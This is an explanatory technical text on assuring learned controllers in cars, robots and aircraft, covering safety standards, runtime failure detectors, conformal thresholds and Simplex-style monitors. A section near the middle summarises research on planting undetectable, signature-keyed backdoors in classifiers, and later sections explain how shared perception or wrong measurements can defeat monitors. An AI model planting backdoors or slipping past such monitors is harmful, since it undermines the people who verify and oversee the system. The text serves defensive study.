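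The technology class depends on how well engineers can show that an element is safe. In Class I, existing functional safety standards are sufficient. In Class II, they are not, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the missing evidence. In Class III, no known methods provide it. A large driving policy would be in Class II or III, depending on whether an assessor accepts the available tests as adequate evidence.

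The usage level describes what the AI does.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make those decisions | A network that reports signs of brake wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, and can make decisions automatically there | A tool that generates part of a safety program |
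| B2 | Used only in development, and cannot make those decisions | A tool that suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A driving policy that makes a separate emergency brake act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and kept from affecting it | A network that recommends music |

The two classifications are independent. A network may be in Class III whether it controls the brakes or selects songs, but only the first use requires evidence that it is safe. A network's usage level can also change when engineers redesign the equipment around it, even if its weights stay the same.

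TR 5469 describes properties, risks and methods but does not set requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for using AI inside safety functions, for using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, and for using AI to design, develop and verify safety functions. Developers are to use it together with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the document includes details on machine learning and considers how security threats can affect safety.

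The new series was still in development in spring 2026. The comment period for a committee draft of Part 3, which contains examples, closed on 11 April, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. The draft's wording could still change.

IEEE 7009, the *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), deals more directly with what a system does after something goes wrong. Under it, developers measure and test a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong, and improve the design if the result is unsatisfactory. The standard is intended for regulators and users as well as developers.

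A graded scale lets an engineer distinguish a car that handles a few failures from one that handles many, which a plain "fail-safe" label does not. But, as with fault injection, the result depends on which failures the engineer thinks to test.

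## How well failures of a learned policy can be detected at run time

A safe stop needs a trigger, which in a pair of computers that check each other is a difference between two outputs that should be equal. A learned policy has no equivalent reference output, because a second copy would repeat its mistakes, and a program that could compute the right steering angle for every image would make the policy unnecessary. Engineers therefore build detectors that use indirect signs to estimate whether the policy is going wrong.

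### Why a wrong output can look normal

In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) simulated a group of automated cars that followed a human-driven one and used a neural network to read traffic signs. A second program used the network's output, the car's speed, the distance to the car ahead and the quality of the sensor data to calculate the probabilities of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure".

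Without a monitor on the sign reader, "fully safe" was the most likely state in two of the three cases where the sign was misread, with a probability of 0.42. The probabilities were the same as for a correctly read sign, because the second program had no information about whether the reading was right. In one test, the network read an 80 km/h sign as 120, so a car travelling at 110 would appear to be within the limit.

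Many networks calculate a probability for each possible output, and a low probability can signal a possible failure. But because training adjusts these probabilities only on the training data, a network may give a wrong answer a probability of 99 percent when the image is unfamiliar.

*SAFE* (2025) tested whether confidence can be used to detect failures in vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. It used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50 percent. On unfamiliar tasks in simulation, four scores based on the models' confidence had average ROC-AUCs between 54 and 62 percent.

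An error may take many steps to show. A robot that grips a mug too close to the rim can carry it normally for several seconds before it slips. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) date a failure from the first obvious mistake, or from when progress has stalled so badly that someone needs to intervene. An alarm after that point may limit the damage but cannot prevent the failure.

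### Distance from the training data

One family of detectors measures how far the current input lies from the data used in training. The result is an out-of-distribution score. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is a list of measurements, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how much they vary, separately and together. With a single measurement, D is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, an image with a brightness of 40 scores 4. The measurements can also be activations, the intermediate numbers that a network calculates between its input and its output. The detector in *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies the formula to activations from a robot policy's last layer.

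SafeML, the monitor that Arshadizadeh and colleagues added to their cars, uses a different distance measure. It compares the colour values in the image with those in training images of the sign the network identified, and a large difference marks the classification as unreliable. In all eight flagged cases, "critical ML failure" became the most likely state, and the car was designed to fall back on a simpler form of cruise control. Two of the eight were false alarms, because the network had classified the sign correctly. They also report that SafeML occasionally missed a misclassification. They focused on images that the network had misclassified, so their study gives no general detection or false-alarm rate.

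One of the misread signs was dark and had little contrast, which changes the colour values a lot. A clear, bright image of a sign with a sticker over one digit might have ordinary colour values.

Distance detectors need no examples of failure, which helps because failures are varied and hard to collect. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, trained several detectors on successful runs alone, in a framework called FAIL-Detect. The most consistent one learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise of a standard size. The same conversion tends to give a larger result for an unfamiliar observation, and the detector uses the size of the result as its score.

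The detectors were tested on four simulated tasks, such as putting a square on a peg, and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. The best detectors had an average balanced accuracy of about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs that raise an alarm and the share of successful runs that do not. A detector could reach 76 percent by catching 76 percent of failures while raising false alarms on 24 percent of successes. These averages use the best score in each case, so someone installing a single detector could not count on matching them.

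A policy can still act correctly on an unfamiliar input. When Xu and colleagues gave the robot a green towel instead of a white or grey one, or crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, most detectors became less accurate. Some raised alarms on nearly every run, including successful ones. Detectors can also miss failures, which is harder to notice. If a driving policy has learned to avoid traffic cones instead of emergency scenes, a fire scene without cones may look much like an ordinary street, and the detector's score can stay low.

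### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, usually from different starting weights. All of them receive the same input, and the score is the spread of their outputs. If five driving networks propose steering angles of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 degrees, the standard deviation is 0.06 degrees. If they propose −5, 3, 8, 0 and 4 degrees, the average is still 2 degrees, but the standard deviation is 4.3 degrees.

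Networks trained from different starting weights should disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, because the training data push them toward similar answers on familiar inputs, while their answers elsewhere depend more on those arbitrary weights. Disagreement can therefore serve as a warning, but, as with voting, it misses mistakes that the networks share, and correct networks can also disagree.

An ensemble of five networks also needs about five times the computation of one. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison for this reason, and because a method that needs less computation had done better in earlier work. That method uses one small network with fixed random weights and trains a second to match its outputs on data from successful runs. The two networks give similar outputs on familiar data but tend to diverge on unfamiliar data.

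Another substitute is to sample several actions from a single policy that chooses its actions partly at random, and measure how much they differ. In the *SAFE* experiments, the spread among ten sampled actions gave an average ROC-AUC of about 71 percent on unfamiliar tasks. Generating ten samples instead of one made one policy 1.5 times slower and another 2.2 times slower.

### Consistency of actions over time

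Many robot policies plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again. Successive plans overlap, so a detector can compare their actions for the same moment. If one plan moves the arm left at that moment and the next moves it right, the policy may be failing at its task.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that uses this comparison to detect erratic behaviour. A steady policy can still do the wrong thing, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to judge whether the robot is making progress. Combining detectors can increase false alarms. If each of two detectors raises an alarm on 5 percent of successful runs, the pair may do so on up to 10 percent.

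Xu and colleagues tested Sentinel's consistency score by itself. The score compares a batch of 256 sampled plans with the previous batch. Computing it took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their own best score. In nearly all the simulated cases, Sentinel's average alarm time was later than the time a successful run took to finish. The steering fault described earlier allowed only about 0.55 seconds before the correction had to begin.

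VLA-FAIL compares plans that the policy has already generated, so the comparison needs no extra samples. But this kind of consistency score does not work for a policy that plans only one action at a time, because its plans do not overlap.

### Classifiers on internal activations

A detector can also learn to recognize failure from the policy's internal activations. Developers record these activations during many runs, label each run as a success or a failure, and train a small network to distinguish the two. At run time, this network takes the current activations, often with those from earlier steps, and outputs a failure score.

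The detector in *SAFE* works this way. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, its better version reached an average ROC-AUC of 78 percent, against 74 percent for the best alternative. In one simulator, successful runs ended early while failed runs continued to the time limit, so a detector could have scored perfectly from elapsed time alone. The evaluation therefore cut every run of a task to the length of the shortest one.

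In tests on a real robot arm, with 13 tasks run 60 times each, no detector scored above 64 percent on unfamiliar tasks. The tasks were more varied than in simulation, and their failures may have had less in common. In two of the published examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

Podolinsky and colleagues try to warn of failures earlier. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the failure, because the later part shows what a failed run looks like, not what leads to failure. *VLA-Scope* (2026) takes a simpler approach and predicts the outcome of the whole run from a weighted sum of features, so an engineer can see how much the policy's actions and its activations each contribute to the score.

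All these classifiers need recorded failures. Developers can collect them by letting a robot drop mugs for a week, but they cannot collect real collisions with cyclists this way. A failure unlike those recorded may also produce activations that the classifier classifies as normal.

### The detectors on the same runs

Podolinsky and colleagues compared several detectors on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark. Each score below is the percentage of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent. The last column covers tasks that required a skill, such as stacking objects, that was absent from the detector's training data.

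| Detector | Signal | Familiar tasks | New skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance to successful and failed steps | 71.2 | 15.9 |
| Sentinel's consistency score | Change between successive plans | 24.6 | 21.5 |
| SAFE, recurrent version | Internal activations | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| VLA-TuG | Internal activations | 67.8 | 39.0 |

A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20. The distance detector was the best of these four on familiar tasks but scored below 20 when the skill was new. On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, VLA-TuG scored 25.8 and the SAFE detector 25.1, not much better than chance.

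Podolinsky and colleagues rebuilt the competing detectors themselves and used a language model to label the time of each failure from video. Moving all the failure times two seconds later did not change the detectors' ranking on LIBERO-X. VLA-TuG's calculation took only 0.12 milliseconds per step, so a faster computer would hardly shorten the delay, which comes from waiting for signs of failure to appear in the activations.

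### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Each of these detectors produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to stop the machine. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing this threshold from past runs. The simplest version takes n successful runs that the developers did not use for training and records the highest score in each. For a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest of these n values, where

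k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest value. A new successful run then has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding it at any point.

The guarantee assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if all the runs are independent samples from the same conditions, but it may not hold if the calibration runs took place in summer and the new one takes place in snow.

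The method requires no assumption about how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is. Its guarantee covers only false alarms on successful runs, so a detector that outputs random numbers can satisfy it. The guarantee sets no minimum for the share of failures detected, a measure that corresponds to diagnostic coverage in conventional equipment.

The 5 percent false-alarm rate is also an average over all successful runs and over all the sets of calibration runs that the developers might have collected. The rate could be 20 percent for night-time runs if it is low enough for daytime runs to keep the average at 5 percent.

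SAFE and FAIL-Detect vary the threshold during a run, because normal scores may rise at difficult moments such as a grasp. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes the same approach, with a threshold calculated from successful runs on familiar tasks. If the robot receives an unfamiliar task, the new runs are not exchangeable with those used to set the threshold, and the guarantee on the false alarm rate no longer holds. In the SAFE experiments, the false alarm rate on unfamiliar tasks exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks.

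Podolinsky and colleagues add a requirement for detection. They use a method called Learn-then-Test to look for thresholds that keep the false-alarm rate within a set maximum and detect at least a set share of failures in time. With at least 90 percent probability over the choice of calibration runs, any threshold the method accepts meets both conditions. The method requires labelled failures as well as successes, and it still assumes exchangeable runs. If the data do not support any threshold, it returns none.

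These results are averages over 14 repetitions of the test, each with a different split of the LIBERO-X data, at a permitted false-alarm rate of 20 percent.

| Method | Tasks | False alarms | Failures detected in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | Familiar | 19.2% | 72.9% |
| Conformal threshold | Unfamiliar | 37.2% | 61.8% |
| Learn-then-Test | Familiar | 10.4% | 58.1% |
| Learn-then-Test | Unfamiliar | 15.5% | 37.0% |

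On familiar tasks, the conformal threshold kept the false-alarm rate within the guaranteed limit on average, but the rate exceeded 20 percent in six of the 14 trials. Learn-then-Test returned a threshold in only seven trials, even when the required detection rate was just 35 percent. When the permitted false-alarm rate was 10 percent, it returned no threshold in any trial for any detection target tested.

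### How many alarms are real

Even the 10 percent rate would be far too high for a car that is rarely in danger. Suppose one trip in 10,000 contains a dangerous episode, and a detector catches 95 percent of these while raising a false alarm on 1 percent of the other trips. In a million trips, it catches 95 of the 100 dangerous episodes. It also stops the car on 9,999 safe trips, so only about 0.9 percent of its 10,094 stops are warranted.

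The general formula is Bayes' rule. If p is the share of trips that are dangerous, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Even if every failure were detected (d = 1), the share of warranted stops would rise only from 0.94 to 0.99 percent. For half of the stops to be warranted, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. Setting a conformal threshold for that rate requires at least about 10,500 successful calibration runs, because with fewer there is no k-th value to use.

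Published figures can look much better because test runs fail so often. For the Learn-then-Test threshold in the table, Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 71 percent of alarms are real, but more than half of the runs in their data were failures. If only one run in 10,000 failed, the same guaranteed rates would lower that minimum to 0.02 percent.

Whether a 1 percent false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on the consequences of a stop. In a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each make 60 ten-minute trips a day, the detector would cause about 600 unnecessary stops and catch five or six dangerous episodes daily. If each stop lasts ten minutes, the fleet loses about 1 percent of its working time, which its operator might accept. The bigger concern is that a stopped car can cause a crash or block an ambulance. Even if every warranted stop prevents an accident, the detector does more harm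 than good once a stop has more than a 0.94 percent chance of causing an equally serious one.

If there is time, the operator could have a remote worker check each alarm before the car stops. That worker would see about 106 alarms for every real one. People who deal with alarms that are nearly always false tend to respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If the worker dismisses one real alarm in ten, the detection rate falls from 95 to 85.5 percent.

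A false-alarm rate of 1 percent per trip also requires a much lower rate per check. A detector that checks ten times a second makes 6,000 checks in a ten-minute trip. If the checks were independent, each could have a false-alarm probability of only about 1 in 600,000.

As with a comparator, waiting for several high scores in a row reduces false alarms but delays the response. The detector in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) raises an alarm only after its score stays above the threshold for three frames. If frames were independent, a false-alarm probability of about 1 percent per frame would fall to about one in a million for three frames in a row. In practice, glare that raises the score in one frame will often raise it in the next two, so the reduction is smaller.

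### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

There is also a theoretical limit on what testing can reveal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a dishonest supplier who trains a network for a customer and plants a backdoor in it. The backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the network's output by altering an input very slightly.

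The first construction works for any classifier, a model that assigns inputs to categories. It adds a check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent an electronic message, and changes the output when fine details of the input contain a valid signature. A customer who can only submit inputs and observe outputs would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Cryptographers believe no efficient program can forge one. The proof does not cover a customer who can read the model's code, where the signature check may be visible.

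The second construction withstands full inspection of the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models. In the main case, called random Fourier features, the first layer has random weights and training adjusts only the layer after it. The supplier draws the random weights from a distribution subtly different from the standard one. Telling the two apart would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar result for a simple type of network with one hidden layer of random weights. They do not prove it for networks in which training adjusts every layer, such as a typical driving policy.

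The theorems concern deliberate sabotage and do not show that ordinary errors, which are not hidden behind a secret key, are undetectable. If a network misreads one image in 1,000 in service, 3,000 independent and representative test images have a 95 percent chance of including at least one that it misreads. The same test would almost certainly miss the backdoor, because ordinary images do not contain valid signatures.

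Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a defence that can neutralise some backdoors without revealing whether one exists. It averages the model's outputs over many copies of an input, each with different random noise added. This relies on the correct answer changing only gradually as the input changes.

### Abstaining

A policy with a detector can abstain, giving no action when the detector's score is too high. This makes it the learned counterpart of a fail-silent unit, which gives either correct output or none. However, the policy still gives a wrong action when the detector misses an error.

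Suppose a sign reader would misread 50 of 1,000 images. If a failure detector makes it abstain on 100 images, including 40 of those it would misread, it makes 10 errors on the other 900, and its error rate falls from 5 percent to 1.1 percent. If the detector is no better than chance, the 100 images include only about 5 of the errors, so the reader makes about 45 errors on the other 900 and its error rate stays at 5 percent.

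Average figures can also hide errors that the detector never catches. An abstaining policy that has learned the wrong goal may act confidently and consistently in familiar surroundings, so none of the scores rises. An engineer who calls the policy fail-silent therefore has to state which kinds of error make it abstain, and how often it abstains for each.

When a learned component abstains, the system still needs a way to respond. A car can keep to a low speed until the next sign if its sign reader abstains, but if the policy that steers it abstains at 108 km/h, something else has to steer. The right response also depends on what has gone wrong. For example, the Cruise car pulled over with a person underneath because it had misclassified its collision.

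Podolinsky and colleagues also train VLA-TuG to predict the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object, so that the robot can stop, try again or hand over to a person. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, its top prediction was right 20 to 26 percent of the time, averaged over the kinds of failure, compared with 14 percent for guessing. On the real robot, it was right 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

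## Putting a learned controller under an independent monitor and fallback

Detectors that score a driving policy miss many of its failures, and a policy that abstains at speed leaves nothing steering the car. Engineers can avoid part of this problem by monitoring the car instead of the policy, which removes the need to diagnose what went wrong inside the policy. A runtime monitor checks whether a simpler, verified controller could still keep the car safe, and switches to that controller before it is too late to do so.

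### The Simplex architecture

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, credits this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, to the computer scientist Lui Sha (2001). It combines an untrusted controller, such as a learned policy, with a verified fallback controller and a monitor that can switch between them. Each control cycle has four steps:

1. The policy proposes a command.
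2. The monitor measures the state of the plant, which is the engineers' word for the physical system under control. For a car, the state includes its speed and its distance from obstacles.
3. The monitor calculates whether the fallback could still keep the plant safe if the policy stayed in control until the next check.
4. If it could, the policy's command goes to the actuators. If not, the fallback takes over.

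The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the plant is in the safe set, the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe. If the monitor waited until the plant broke a safety limit, the plant might already be in the inevitable failure set described earlier. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car 0.6 metres from a wall and moving at 160 km/h.

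One such system saved an American F-16 in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the terrain. The untrusted controller here was a human. Auto GCAS did not need to detect that he was unconscious, because it responded to the aircraft's path towards the ground.

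A learned policy may issue a dangerous command because of a missed cyclist, a wrong goal, a corrupted weight or a hidden backdoor, but the monitor's calculation about the car is the same in each case. According to Hobbs and colleagues, verifying the monitor and fallback therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and engineers don't need to repeat it when developers update that controller. They add that engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller. A bad policy would trip the monitor constantly, and every trip relies on the fallback working.

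### A braking rule

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle on a straight road at speed v. The fallback holds the steering straight and brakes at a constant rate b. Let τ be the delay between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take effect. The car travels vτ during the delay and v²/(2b) while braking, so the monitor has to switch when the gap falls to

d = vτ + v²/(2b)

At v = 10 m/s, τ = 0.3 s and b = 4 m/s², this distance is 3 + 12.5 = 15.5 metres. If the policy fails to react to a cyclist who has stopped in the road, the monitor triggers braking at 15.5 metres and the car stops just short of the cyclist.

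A real design needs some margin. If the monitor checks every 50 milliseconds, the car can travel another half metre between checks. The formula also assumes a constant speed during the delay. If the policy is accelerating the car at 2 m/s² when the monitor triggers the switch, the car needs about 17.1 metres.

As with the factory vehicle on a wet floor, the guarantee holds only if the car can brake as hard as the monitor assumes. If the tyres allow only 2 m/s², the car needs 28 metres to stop, and with a monitor that still intervenes at a gap of 15.5 metres, it would hit the cyclist at about 7 m/s (25 km/h). Zheng and colleagues give the example of an icy road, which can defeat such a guarantee if neither the policy nor the monitor's model accounts for it.

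### Correcting single commands

A switch to full braking is abrupt. Engineers can instead let the policy keep control and change only the commands that would lead out of the safe set. Reinforcement learning researchers call a filter that does this a shield. If a policy tells a warehouse robot to move forward into a space where someone is standing, the shield blocks that command and the robot has to do something else. The shield also has to block moves that would leave the robot with only unsafe moves.

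When commands vary continuously, as braking does, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function B(x) of the plant's state x that is zero or positive inside a safe set and negative outside it. The filter chooses the command u closest to the policy's command that satisfies

B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) B(current state)

where γ is a number above 0 and at most 1. It sets the largest share of the remaining margin that the plant may use up in one step.

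In the braking example, B can be the gap minus the distance d. With a gap of 20 metres at 10 m/s, B is 4.5 metres. If γ is 0.1 and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, B must be at least 4.05 metres after the next step. Holding the speed would reduce B to 3.5 metres, so the filter brakes at just under 2 m/s². This is earlier and gentler than the switching monitor, which would do nothing until the gap reached 15.5 metres and then brake at 4 m/s².

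A filter needs a barrier function that always leaves at least one acceptable command within the machine's physical limits, and Zheng and colleagues note that such a function is hard to find. If another car cuts in and stops 12 metres ahead, B drops to −3.5 and even full braking cannot prevent a collision. In less extreme cases, a badly designed function may rule out every command even though a safe one exists. According to the review, advanced designs therefore tend to use a filter for small corrections and switch to a fallback when the filter has no solution.

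### When the monitor relies on the policy's perception

The braking rule needs a measurement of the gap. Suppose this measurement comes from the same neural network that detects obstacles for the policy, and the network misses the cyclist. The nearest object it reports is a parked van 80 metres ahead. As the car closes in on the cyclist, the reported gap stays far above 15.5 metres, so the rule never triggers. The car hits the cyclist at 10 m/s, even though the monitor and brakes work and the fallback has been verified.

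This is a common-cause failure, because one mistake disables both the policy and its protection. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger for any verified component that relies on learned perception. If the system's perception misses a pedestrian, its later reasoning can be formally correct given what it perceived but still wrong about the actual scene.

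The monitor therefore needs its own way of detecting obstacles. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex, in which the monitor uses LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A conventional algorithm groups the LiDAR's measurements into obstacles without a neural network. It does not identify an obstacle, but engineers can prove that it detects one of height y at distance x if

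y ≥ kx + m

where k and m depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings.

This formula implies a speed limit, because the car must be able to stop within the guaranteed detection distance. For example, if k is 0.02 and m is 0.2 metres (invented values), the algorithm detects an obstacle 1 metre tall from 40 metres away. This allows about 60 km/h with the brakes and delay used above. For an obstacle half a metre tall, the distance falls to 15 metres and the speed limit to about 35 km/h.

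Perception Simplex is safe under its assumptions but stops too often, since it may brake for an obstacle in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the monitor and the learned system. The monitor first sends the learned planner the limits its plan would break, and overrides it only if the new plan is also unsafe. The monitor also uses the lane markings that the learned system detects. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles farther to the side.

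Bansal and colleagues prove that the monitor can use learned lane markings and still keep the original guarantee if the lane detector and the obstacle detector do not use each other's outputs. The guarantee covers a failure of the obstacle detector alone. If the lane detector fails too, the car may be less safe than with Perception Simplex, because the monitor could place a real obstacle in the wrong lane. In the tests, one driving model produced both outputs from the same sensors, so a single cause, such as glare, might affect both.

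Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and scenario. To simulate a network that had missed an obstacle, they replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the learned driver without a monitor collided in every run, while both monitored versions stopped in time in every run. With the obstacle in the next lane, no version collided, but some finished the route more often than others.

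| System | Runs completed | Average time of completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 100% | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 10% | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane markings | 70% | 15.1 s |

The driving model in these runs could not accept limits from the monitor, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning in a second simulator. There the car got past the obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

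The simulated roads had clear weather and no other traffic. The proof assumes that the sensors work correctly and that obstacles are stationary, although it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car. The guarantee therefore does not cover a child running into the road or heavy smoke that scatters the laser light.

### How many wrong measurements a monitor can tolerate

Adding sensors helps only if the monitor can still reach the right decision when some of them are wrong. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) derives the exact condition for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. Suppose that up to q measurement channels may be wrong by any amount, and nobody knows which. A monitor that interrupts the controller only when the plant has actually left its permitted region can guarantee safety if and only if, after any 2q channels are removed, the remaining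 ones still determine every quantity that defines the safe set.

In mathematical terms, let the matrix A describe how the plant changes from one step to the next, let C describe what the remaining channels measure, and let H pick out the quantities that matter for safety. The condition is

N(A, C) ⊆ ker H for every choice of 2q removed channels

Here N(A, C) contains the differences between states that the remaining channels cannot reveal, and ker H contains the differences that do not affect safety. Any difference that the remaining channels cannot reveal must therefore have no effect on safety.

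With three sensors that each measure the gap, the monitor can tolerate one wrong reading, because one sensor remains after any two are removed. This matches the 2f + 1 units needed to outvote f faulty ones. With two sensors, one might report 14 metres and the other 40, and the monitor cannot determine which is right. It can still brake whenever either reading is below 15.5 metres. This keeps the car safe if at least one sensor is right, but a faulty sensor can stop the car unnecessarily. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor this cautious preserves safety as long as its set of possible states includes the true one.

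The monitor can work with incomplete information about the plant. In a model network with six radio cells, defining safety by the total load instead of the load on every cell raised the number of wrong channels the monitor could tolerate from one to three. If trusted channels can determine the plant's state on their own, the monitor can tolerate errors in all the other channels at once.

The theorem assumes a linear model, noise-free measurements and an immediate switch. The "only if" half also assumes that the untrusted controller can drive the plant into the states the monitor cannot distinguish. With random noise, the condition is still necessary but no longer makes safety certain.

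For a car, q has to account for failures that share a cause. If smoke can blind all five cameras at once, q is at least five. Adding radar would help more than adding five more cameras, which would only raise q to ten.

### Evidence from aircraft

Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269-21. It covers methods for bounding the behaviour of complex aircraft functions during operation, according to its title in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the standard and its predecessor the first recommendations for certifying systems with runtime assurance, the general name for monitors of this kind. The paper describes runtime assurance as the most likely route to certifying advanced controllers until engineers can prove more about neural networks. It notes that Auto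 GCAS, the best-known example of runtime assurance, contains no machine learning.

Learned controllers have flown on the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 also known as VISTA. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a team in Air Combat Evolution, a US military research programme, trained a new type of neural network for live flight within six months. But the aircraft did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents, and its missions were limited to air combat. Although these flights show that a network can control a fighter, they do not show that a monitor can contain the network's mistakes.

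A barrier-function filter has flown on the same aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 test scenarios over five flights at Edwards Air Force Base. The filter continually predicts where a backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, from 0 percent backup when the aircraft is well inside its limits to 100 percent at the boundary. Pilots tried to break limits on acceleration, altitude and location, but the filter kept the aircraft within every limit in every test.

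Fourteen successes alone are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the case for the filter depends mainly on its mathematics and the accuracy of the aircraft model. The flights also used a human pilot instead of a learned controller. The filter treats both alike, so in principle this makes little difference, but a network might change its commands faster than a pilot would, or in patterns no pilot would produce.

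There is less evidence for the combination. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a neural network under a safety filter on a detailed model of the X-62A, but only in simulation. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a report by Cofer and colleagues on a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with runtime assurance.

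### Unnecessary interventions

A safe monitor can still make a machine nearly useless. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, observe that recovery controllers are very likely to disrupt the machine's task. A simple fallback also has to act early. At 20 m/s, the car in the braking example needs 56 metres to stop. If it could instead move 2 metres to the side, accelerating sideways at 4 m/s², it would clear a narrow obstacle within about 26 metres. A monitor whose fallback can only brake would therefore intervene in many situations where a monitor whose fallback can also steer could still wait.

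Designers can reduce this drawback with a more capable fallback, but they then have more to verify. If the fallback can swerve, for example, the monitor must first check that the space beside the car is free. Designers can also adjust the switching rule to the conditions, such as by measuring the road's grip instead of always assuming a wet surface. Lazarus and colleagues use reinforcement learning to decide when to switch, balancing safety against disruption. The switching rule is then itself learned, so a designer who wants a guarantee still needs a simple, verified limit behind it.

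The designers of Auto GCAS treated unnecessary interventions as a safety problem, because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot predicted that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off. The requirements therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

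### Tasks without a verified fallback

Some machines have no simple controller that can keep them safe. If a humanoid robot's learned balance policy fails, for example, the monitor may have no better controller to switch to.

The fallback, however, only has to reach and hold a safe state, not perform the robot's task. A car may do this by stopping, and an aeroplane by flying in circles. Hobbs and colleagues also list studies of runtime assurance for two-legged walking, so the problem is not hopeless. Designers can limit the policy to movements from which a verified controller can recover, for instance by keeping the robot's steps short and slow.

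Al-Eryani also requires the fallback to have more control authority over the plant than the policy has, since otherwise it may be unable to undo the policy's actions. If no restriction leaves a workable fallback, the designer has to protect people by other means, such as keeping them out of the robot's reach.

### Hazards that are hard to write as a boundary

A monitor can enforce a minimum gap because the gap is a number. It is harder to define rules for staying out of a fire scene, which a Zoox car drove into, or for keeping out of an ambulance's way, since a car can create these hazards without hitting anything and can block an ambulance while standing still. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues call the difficulty of turning such requirements into precise rules the "specification bottleneck". Even "maintain a safe distance" must be defined more precisely for the context before a monitor can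 check it.

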